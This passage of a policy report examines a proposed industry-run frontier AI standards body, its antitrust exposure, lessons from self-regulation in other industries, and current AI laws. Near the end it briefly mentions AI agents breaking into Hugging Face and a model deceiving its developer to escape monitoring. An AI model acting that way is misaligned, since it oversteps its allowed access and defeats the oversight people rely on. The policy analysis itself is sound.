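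Bessent then helped develop a different plan, which Wiles was reviewing by mid-July. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the watchdog would be independent and would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. The plan offered Wall Street firms and AI companies a larger part in setting safety standards because the former wanted less risk from cyberattacks and the latter wanted more consistent treatment. It remained unclear who would pay for the watchdog, what tests it would use and what exactly the SEC would do.

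Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cited two people who had seen the draft. The draft had reportedly stalled by 28 August (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

Accounts of the reason differ in emphasis. Stan relayed that the order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both could be true, since officials who already had doubts may have listened to the two executives. Either way, the order alone would not have been enough to make developers obey an AI body. A president can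 direct federal agencies, but the body would have needed a basis in statute, as FINRA has.

According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved. It is therefore unclear whether SAFA is meant to replace federal oversight or prepare for it. At least at first, the companies did not choose to operate without a supervisor. But if SAFA operates for several years without one, it will have its own staff, practices and donors by the time Congress considers a law, and the companies may then argue that none is needed.

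### What SAFA would do

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun discussing a joint standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on the industry to coordinate its testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the timetable as the end of 2026 or early 2027 and described the body as having no government oversight.

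SAFA would reportedly have four main tasks. It would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also work out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice and set up a system for certifying independent auditors and their firms.

These tasks match some of the worst gaps in companies' voluntary self-regulation. For example, OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and the White House Accord of September 2026 let each company choose its own auditor and method. A shared definition of a reportable incident, with a deadline for reporting it, would let outsiders tell whether a company had reported late. But SAFA will probably come too late for the first auditors under the accord, because the companies agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026.

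In September, the working group still had not decided who could join SAFA or whether it would run its own tests, and no one had set out its enforcement powers. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models, and ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports similar doubts about its technical expertise. Some wanted to add further tests to CAISI's. This could help, but if the two bodies reached different results for the same model, a developer could quote the more flattering one unless the bodies had agreed in advance whose result counted.

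The choice of leaders will also affect its independence. Candidates for the senior posts reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI until June, Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the independent evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had reportedly not formally approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but both would have a conflict of interest. METR might apply to SAFA for certification as an auditor, and Christiano would be advising on standards for OpenAI, which is tied to his foundation.

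As of 4 December 2026, none of the three companies was known to have announced that SAFA had opened. A news aggregator claimed in October that a joint body had formally launched, but without confirmation from a company, the claim is best treated as a rumour.

The table compares the Forum with the two plans, task by task.

| Task | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
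| Writing rules | Guidance that members may ignore | The body sets thresholds and test methods | Common standards, including what existing promises require |
| Testing | No tests of its own; it publishes methods and funds researchers | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Support for outside testers; its own tests undecided |
| Approving release | No | Later, a compulsory pass for the US market | No such power reported |
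| Requiring disclosure | Members warn one another by agreement | Encourages developers to publish technical details | Rules for reporting incidents |
| Investigating | No | Not spelled out, apart from work on flaws found after release | No such power reported |
| Punishing | Expulsion at most | Exclusion from the US market once the pass is compulsory | Undecided |

SAFA, as reported, would do more than the Forum, but it lacks the threat of losing the American market, which gave Hassabis's plan its force. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern.

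SAFA's founders could give it some force without a statute. Members could sign contracts that let it inspect their records, publish its findings and charge them agreed penalties. Large customers such as banks could refuse to buy models that had not passed its tests. These measures would work better than a pledge, but they depend on companies joining and staying. Meta, which belongs to the Forum, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg believes each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products.

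### Would it protect the leading companies from competition?

Aidan Gomez made his "cartel" accusation in a blog post on 13 September, two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks. His company, Cohere, is a smaller competitor of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so he has an interest in the matter, as they do. Part of the dispute is "who gets to participate", as Gomez put it (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Open-source developers have similar fears about SAFA.

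Part of the concern is that some compliance costs are much the same for a developer of any size. A test for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, takes about as many specialists whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose one developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and another has $200 million. Each must spend $15 million a year on its own testing staff, security and paperwork, and pay the watchdog a flat fee of $5 million. That $20 million is 0.1% of the large developer's revenue and 10% of the small one's.

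Charging the fee in proportion to revenue would help the small developer only a little in this example. To raise the same $10 million, the watchdog would charge the large company about $9.9 million and the small one about $0.1 million. The small developer would still have its $15 million of internal costs, so its burden would fall only from 10% to about 7.5% of revenue. Shared testing tools, which the Council on Foreign Relations recommends, would help more if they reduced the work each company has to do itself.

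None of this justifies exempting the small developer from the tests. If its model could help somebody build a biological weapon, the company's small size would not make the potential victims any safer. The cost is a reason to make testing cheaper, and perhaps to subsidise it, for any developer whose model is dangerous enough to need it.

The content of the rules can also favour the companies that write them. Hassabis suggested that the assessments check whether a model shows its reasoning in human-readable text. This may be a sensible safety measure, because people can monitor reasoning they can read. But it would also count against a competitor whose model reasoned in a more efficient form that people couldn't follow. Three companies whose own models would pass are poorly placed to judge whether the safety benefit is worth the loss of a rival method.

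A company that runs its model on its own servers can correct a flaw after release, watch for misuse and switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things to copies that people have downloaded, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. The safety argument for testing a model before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones. But a rule that required developers to be able to fix or withdraw a released model would effectively ban open-weight models. That would help Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. Such a rule might still be justified for some extremely dangerous model, but it would need evidence from people who do not sell closed models.

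Supporters of the plan can point to its exemptions, its openness to new members and its independent directors. The exemptions are their strongest argument, since Hassabis's plan would exempt most startups and universities entirely. But exemption depends on capability, not size, so a small company that built a frontier model would go from paying nothing to paying the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. 李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or many open-source developers. That would spare them the cost for now, but they could later come under standards that others had written.

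Any organisation can become a Frontier Lab in Hassabis's scheme by building a good enough model, but this status mainly brings duties and, as he sees it, prestige. It does not guarantee a vote on the rules. A company just behind the leaders would be outside the group while the group set the rules that company would face the following year. Seats for smaller developers, public drafts and a right of appeal would answer Gomez better than open membership does.

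Independent directors would help if they were in the majority and the companies did not choose them. Even then, the Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which the public representatives' interests shift and move the board away from public priorities. It also points out that a body which measures only what companies and security agencies fear would neglect the public's worries about jobs, privacy and inequality. Other countries have a similar complaint. TechCentral noted that the plan gives African governments no voice in the body that would decide which models reach their markets.

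### What US antitrust law allows

American law already limits what such a group could do to its competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They are usually more lenient with safety standards, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, because buyers gain from knowing that a product is safe. The companies can therefore lawfully write common tests, as long as they do not rig the process.

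The Supreme Court considered a rigged vote in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private fire-safety association published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted. The association was considering whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, as an alternative to steel. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, and it failed by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit. Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence governments, which antitrust law permits. The Court held that this defence did not cover the harm the private standard itself had done in the market, apart from any government's adoption of it.

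The prospect of Congress adopting SAFA's standards would therefore not excuse its members for using them against a competitor. If the founders packed a committee to fail open-weight models, they could face a claim much like Indian Head's, but they would have a much better defence if they excluded such models after a fair process that relied on independent experts.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) suggests that an industry-run AI watchdog could be held liable if its officials used its authority to harm a company. The society, a non-profit, published safety codes for boilers. Hydrolevel had begun selling a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant seller of such devices was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the relevant code. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's,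 and the committee's chairman prepared an unfavourable reply on the society's behalf. The dominant seller's sales staff then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe. The Court held the society liable because its officials had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had not approved the scheme and stood to gain nothing from it.

An AI watchdog would answer similar questions all the time, such as whether a new kind of safeguard satisfies its rules. SAFA would be safer if employees of member companies took no part in rulings on their competitors and the affected company could appeal. A 2004 act of Congress also gives some protection to standards bodies that are open, balance the interests involved and provide for appeals. Such a body can limit its antitrust liability to actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. The act does not extend this protection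 to the companies that take part.

An agreement to slow down carries much more antitrust risk than an agreement on tests. If three leading developers promised each other to release no new models for six months, a court could treat this as a limit on output, one of the practices antitrust law condemns most readily. A good motive might not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful and left exceptions to Congress. A company can still pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. A rule that nobody may release a model until it passes a safety test is also easier to defend than a fixed delay, because each developer can go ahead as soon as its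 own model passes.

In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commission rates, which would normally be illegal, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those rates. A standards body with comparable backing from Congress might be able to coordinate the slowdown Hassabis described. SAFA, with no federal overseer, could not rely on that precedent.

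OpenAI has claimed that it needs no antitrust waiver. That is probably right for common tests, incident reports and auditor certification if the process is fair, but much more doubtful for a joint slowdown. Sympathetic officials could not remove the antitrust risk, because competitors can also sue, as Indian Head and Hydrolevel both did.

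## When has industry self-regulation worked elsewhere, and why?

Industry self-regulation has worked best where inspectors could check what each company did and a government regulator was ready to punish companies that ignored the inspectors. American nuclear power after 1979 is the strongest example. In the 1990s, the chemical industry's scheme had no independent inspectors or real penalties, and its members cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it. Frontier AI currently looks more like the chemical industry, although it has far fewer companies.

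### What makes a company comply

The usual economic model of compliance goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. A company obeys a rule if the penalty it can expect for a breach is at least as large as the cost of obeying:

*p* × *F* ≥ *C*

Here *p* is the chance that somebody detects the breach, *F* is the penalty and *C* is the cost of compliance.

Suppose a safety rule requires an AI developer to delay a new model, which would cost it $200 million in lost profit. If the developer has a 30% chance of being caught when it releases the model anyway, the penalty must be at least $200 million ÷ 0.3, or about $667 million, to deter it. An association that can only expel its members will struggle to impose a penalty that large. If membership is worth $100 million to the developer, the expected loss from expulsion is only $30 million. Even if detection were certain, the developer would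 lose only $100 million by breaking the rule and would save $200 million.

These figures are invented, and real managers often don't know the odds and may care about more than money. But the model helps identify what could make a weak penalty enough.

A company is more likely to comply if its rivals do too, because much of the cost of a delay comes from customers buying from competitors in the meantime. If those lost sales account for $150 million of the $200 million, a delay that applies to every developer costs the company only $50 million, and a penalty of $167 million is enough to make it comply. A company can therefore sincerely want an industry-wide rule but refuse to follow it alone.

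A shared reputation gives a company only a limited reason to regulate itself. Suppose that skipping the delay adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster, and that the disaster would cost each of six leading developers $5 billion in lost customers and new restrictions. The expected loss to the six is $300 million, but the developer that skips the delay bears only $50 million of it. The other five have good reason to want a watchdog, though each also has reason to skip its own delay. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies this as a central difficulty, since the whole industry often bears the cost when one company fails to regulate itself.

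| Situation | Net cost of the delay to the developer | Penalty needed at 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals don't delay | $200 million | $667 million |
| Rivals don't delay, but the developer counts its own losses from a disaster | $150 million | $500 million |
| Rivals also delay | $50 million | $167 million |
| Rivals also delay, and the developer counts its own losses from a disaster | Nothing | None |

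The result in the last row depends on managers believing in the risk of disaster. If they don't, the delay still costs $50 million, more than the $30 million expected penalty from expulsion, so the developer doesn't comply. Now suppose a scandal over the breach would make Congress ten percentage points more likely to pass a law costing the developer $1 billion. That adds $100 million to the penalty for a breach that comes to light, so the expected penalty rises to 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million, and the developer complies. If Congress loses interest, the expected penalty drops back to $30 million, which is again less than the cost of the delay.

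### Law as a backstop, and law as something to avoid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, gives one of the two leading accounts of how law affects self-regulation. It arranges a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, and the regulator tries it first and uses it most often. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, and finally the suspension or loss of the company's licence. Most cases stay near the bottom because companies know about the penalties at the top. The regulator needs both persuasion and penalties, because prosecuting everyone wastes money and antagonises companies that would have cooperated, and persuasion alone doesn't work on a company that refuses.

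The intermediate penalties in the pyramid matter too, because a regulator whose only serious penalty is to close a major company will rarely dare to use it, and the company knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and breaking them is an offence. California's SB 53 is close to this, but no regulator approves a developer's safety framework before it takes effect.

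In the other account, companies regulate themselves to prevent a law from being passed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest in which political campaigning is costly for the public. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and the campaign to pass it would cost $30 million. If the industry does nothing, the campaign is worthwhile. But if companies voluntarily provide protection worth $70 million, the law would add only $30 million, no more than the campaign would cost. The companies avoid the stricter law, and the public does as well as it would have by campaigning and winning.

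Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way. Maxwell and colleagues used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less toxic pollution. The measure is imperfect because members may also pressure companies as customers or neighbours.

This bargain protects the public only if companies can't easily withdraw their part. A factory that has installed pollution-control equipment will probably keep it, but an AI company can rewrite its safety policy in a few weeks, and several have done so. In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the threat of punishment remains after a company starts to behave well, whereas under pre-emption, good behaviour removes the threat and the company may then stop behaving well.

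Companies may also hesitate to regulate themselves for fear of showing regulators how much they can do. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, model a regulator that can choose how strictly to treat each firm. In their model, self-regulation may prevent a law, but if a law passes anyway, the regulator may demand more from the greener firms. Similarly, an AI developer that demonstrated an expensive safeguard could give regulators a reason to require it. A regulator could reduce this fear by applying the same minimum standard to every firm.

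### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In the 1980s a series of accidents damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people polled did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Nash compared American trade associations' environmental codes and found that they emerged only in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe.

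Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered procedures and left each company to choose its own targets. A company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Each company's chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. By the time of the main study of the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

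*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, using the emissions records that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with the amount they would expect from its size and line of business.

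Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to belong to the programme, perhaps because membership protected them from criticism. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies. There is therefore only weak evidence that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and there was no sign in either analysis that it helped them improve faster.

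Over the same period, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. King and Lenox's comparison of members with non-members casts doubt on crediting Responsible Care with this fall, although they suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by turning critics' attention to companies outside it. Their data also have gaps. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, and the study did not measure accidents or injuries to workers, where the codes might have done more good.

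Before this study, Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) called Responsible Care far-reaching and sophisticated but identified collective action problems in it. A former member of the American association's Public Advisory Panel argues in *Environmental Ethics* that corporate self-regulation might achieve part of what government regulation would, but nowhere near enough.

The association eventually changed the scheme. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, called the programme's development remarkable, even if it had begun as an attempt to head off regulation. King and Lenox studied an earlier period, so we can't tell from their results whether the later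 version worked. But the changes suggest that the industry had come to see self-assessment as inadequate.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but has shared them with the utilities' chief executives, so those with badly run plants have had to face their peers. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees concluded that the system had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The utilities were "hostages" because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

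Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

King and Lenox point to three differences from the chemical industry that may explain INPO's success. First, INPO oversaw fewer companies. Second, government regulation limited competition between utilities, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs was unlikely to lose its customers to a neighbouring utility. Third, the nuclear industry had the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and the NRC then inspected the plant itself. In one case, the NRC ordered a shutdown.

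The evidence for INPO's success is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care, because every nuclear utility joined INPO and Rees had no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO probably improved safety, but nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement it caused. Its secrecy may have made utilities more candid, but it also meant the public had to take the results on trust.

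### Stockbrokers and compulsory membership

FINRA, Demis Hassabis's model for an AI standards body, oversees more than 3,000 competing firms, too many for them all to know each other. It works without a small, close group like INPO's because federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join, so an expelled broker loses its business. In the worked example, this would be like raising the value of membership from $100 million to the whole value of the company.

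A body like this can still protect its members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined quotes for 100 heavily traded NASDAQ stocks. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, was supposed to police these dealers, and in 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to. The association had to give public representatives more power and agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

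Two academics with public data detected the pattern, and a supervisor with legal powers made the self-regulator change. Neither outside research nor government supervision is reliable by itself. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, was a prominent member of the same dealers' association, and FINRA and its predecessor inspected his brokerage for years without uncovering the fraud. The SEC also missed it, despite receiving six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008, according to its inspector general.

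### When the company controls the checker

In aircraft certification, by contrast, the regulator delegates some of its work to employees of the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises staff at Boeing to check parts of a new aircraft on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything and because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. Airliners became very safe under this system.

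Self-regulation failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated the software, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A US House committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. It also found conflicts of interest among the employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

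Boeing had commercial reasons to play down the changes. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required pilots to train in a simulator. But in January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding of the aircraft would cost it more than $18 billion, far more than extra training or a second sensor. Even this large financial incentive failed to prevent the crashes, because such incentives work only on managers who recognise the danger in time. The FAA did little better. After the first crash, it estimated that there might be 15 more over the life of the fleet without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. Congress kept the system of delegation but gave the FAA more control over the employees who act for it.

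Outside auditors can have much the same conflict of interest if the company pays them. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions during three visits a year. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

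The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. Half of them, chosen at random, entered a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

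The researchers also sent engineers to repeat readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors had put about 16% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers put about 44% above it. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Under the reformed system the two sets of readings were much closer, with auditors putting about 33% over the limit and the engineers 39%. Auditors were also 80% less likely than under the old system to report falsely that a plant complied.

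Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the reform is unlikely to have simply attracted more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

If audits were the only way to discover a breach, the old system would have caught roughly 35% of breaches and the new one roughly 86%. Under the earlier model, the penalty needed to deter breaches of a rule that costs $200 million to obey would fall from about $570 million to about $230 million.

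The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show which one mattered most, and a similar reform might have a different effect in another industry. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, random checks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to find clients. The reform also relied on a regulator that punished polluters. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. Without such enforcement, honest reports would have given the plants much less reason to clean up.

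### Which companies keep their promises

A company's willingness to regulate itself also depends on how a regulator treats it and its competitors. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. These facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment.

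The second finding may seem to contradict the model, in which a greater threat always helps. One explanation is that a company volunteering under threat wants to satisfy the regulator and stops once it has, while a company that volunteers freely is more likely to be sincere. This fits the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, where a regulator persuades first and keeps its penalties in the background. It also complicates the pre-emption account, because a promise a company makes only to avoid a law may be less reliable than its wording suggests.

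Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. If the same is true of AI, the developers that missed the Seoul pledge's deadline for publishing a safety framework are the least likely to keep another pledge.

### How frontier AI compares

INPO and FINRA are both fairly successful, but they have little in common apart from regular inspections and a federal regulator with power over their members. INPO oversees a small group of companies that barely compete, and FINRA oversees thousands that do. A small membership therefore helps but isn't essential if the law makes everyone join. A bad shared reputation got the chemical companies to start a programme, but it wasn't enough to make the programme work.

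| Condition | Nuclear power (INPO) | Stockbrokers (FINRA) | Chemicals (Responsible Care, 1990–1996) | Frontier AI (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | A few dozen, with little competition | More than 3,000, in competition | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 companies | A dozen or more, in fierce competition |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Moderate | Strong | Strong in some countries, but companies disagree about it |
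| Measurable harm | Plant inspections and operating records | Trading and customer records | Emissions, which factories must report by law | No common measure |
| Regulator behind the body | NRC | SEC | None that enforced the codes | None in the US government; the EU and some states regulate developers directly |
| Power to exclude | Indirect, through the NRC | Yes, by law | Expulsion from the association, never used | No power to keep a developer out of the market |

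Having few companies is the condition that frontier AI meets best. Six developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and a group of that size can easily notice who is missing from a meeting or a safety report. But nuclear utilities could be strict with one another because they weren't competing for the same customers. AI developers are, and some of their strongest competitors are in China or offer models that anyone may download. Even if an American industry body got its members to delay releases together, these competitors wouldn't have to wait, so a member would still lose some customers by waiting.

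AI developers share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's Medicare breach, the Australian government proposed rules that would also apply to OpenAI's competitors. But Mark Zuckerberg thinks each company should answer for the safety of its own products, which is the opposite of the nuclear utilities' view. Meta evidently doesn't think OpenAI's safety failures threaten its own business.

King and Lenox also warn that a shared reputation can encourage companies to protect their image without fixing the underlying problem. Fishermen who overfish eventually run out of fish, so they have a direct reason to limit the catch. A chemical company suffers from its pollution mainly when the public objects, so its trade association can help it by changing public opinion without reducing the pollution. AI developers are mostly in the same position as chemical companies. A catastrophe could hurt them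 directly, but in an ordinary year a reassuring report may improve their reputation as much as a safer model would.

Harm is even harder to measure. The study of Responsible Care was possible only because the law made factories report their emissions every year, including factories outside the programme. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable public record exists for AI. Catastrophes are also so rare that a year without one is very weak evidence that a developer is careful. King and Lenox avoided judging chemical companies by their accidents for the same reason.

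One part of the Gujarat reform would nevertheless transfer quite easily to AI. A second team of evaluators could repeat a random sample of an AI auditor's tests on the same version of the model, and the auditor's pay could depend on how well the results matched. This would expose an auditor who had skipped tests or softened the results, but not a test that measured the wrong thing, since both teams would make the same mistake. That was less of a problem in Gujarat, where everyone already agreed on how to measure particle pollution.

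The United States has no equivalent of the NRC for frontier AI. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were the top of a pyramid without the lower steps. Anthropic had no published rule to follow and no warning or modest fine to learn from. Companies fear a penalty they can't predict, but they don't know which precautions will prevent it. The EU has something closer to a middle step, since its fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. That is slightly less than the penalty needed in the example where rivals don't delay.

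The power to exclude is the condition an industry-run AI body would be least able to meet. A broker that leaves FINRA can't simply carry on doing business, but no reported plan for SAFA would stop a developer from leaving and selling the same model the next day. International membership would not necessarily solve this. *Voluntary Codes*, a study of private governance, notes that in many countries a chemical company could belong to its national association without taking part in Responsible Care, and that some national programmes were less rigorous than others. An AI body could likewise be well known in many countries while its members had to follow its rules in only a few.

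## What does the law already require of frontier AI developers?

California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. European Union law requires them to test their most capable models and reduce serious risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, and the American fines are tiny compared with the developers' revenue. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, but in June 2026 the federal government forced a model off the market under export rules that may not have allowed it.

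### The rules compared

The table covers the EU, three American states and China. For Illinois, it lists only the audit duty, which Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes in his overview of American rules.

| Law | Main duties | Who is covered | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data | Models above roughly 10^23 operations, as a guide | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |
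| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Presumed above 10^25 operations | The same | The same | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
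| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit of compliance | — | — | — | Audits from 2028 |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register before launch | Public services in mainland China that could influence public opinion; no compute threshold | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | Suspension of the service, plus fines under data and cybersecurity laws | 15 August 2023 |

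China comes closest to requiring a licence. A company can't lawfully open a chatbot to the Chinese public until the authorities have accepted its registration. But the national standard used to assess models lists 31 risks, mostly about what the model writes, such as political subversion, discrimination and false information. A model could pass the assessment even if it could help somebody attack a power grid. China's rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only internally, whereas California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

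New York's legislators originally went further than California's. The bill they passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act dropped the ban but kept the duties to publish and report.

The events of 2026 exposed a weakness in California's law, SB 53. A developer may rewrite its safety framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law would therefore not have stopped a company from abandoning a promise to pause, although the company would have had to explain why.

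The other weakness is the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so it's doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack.

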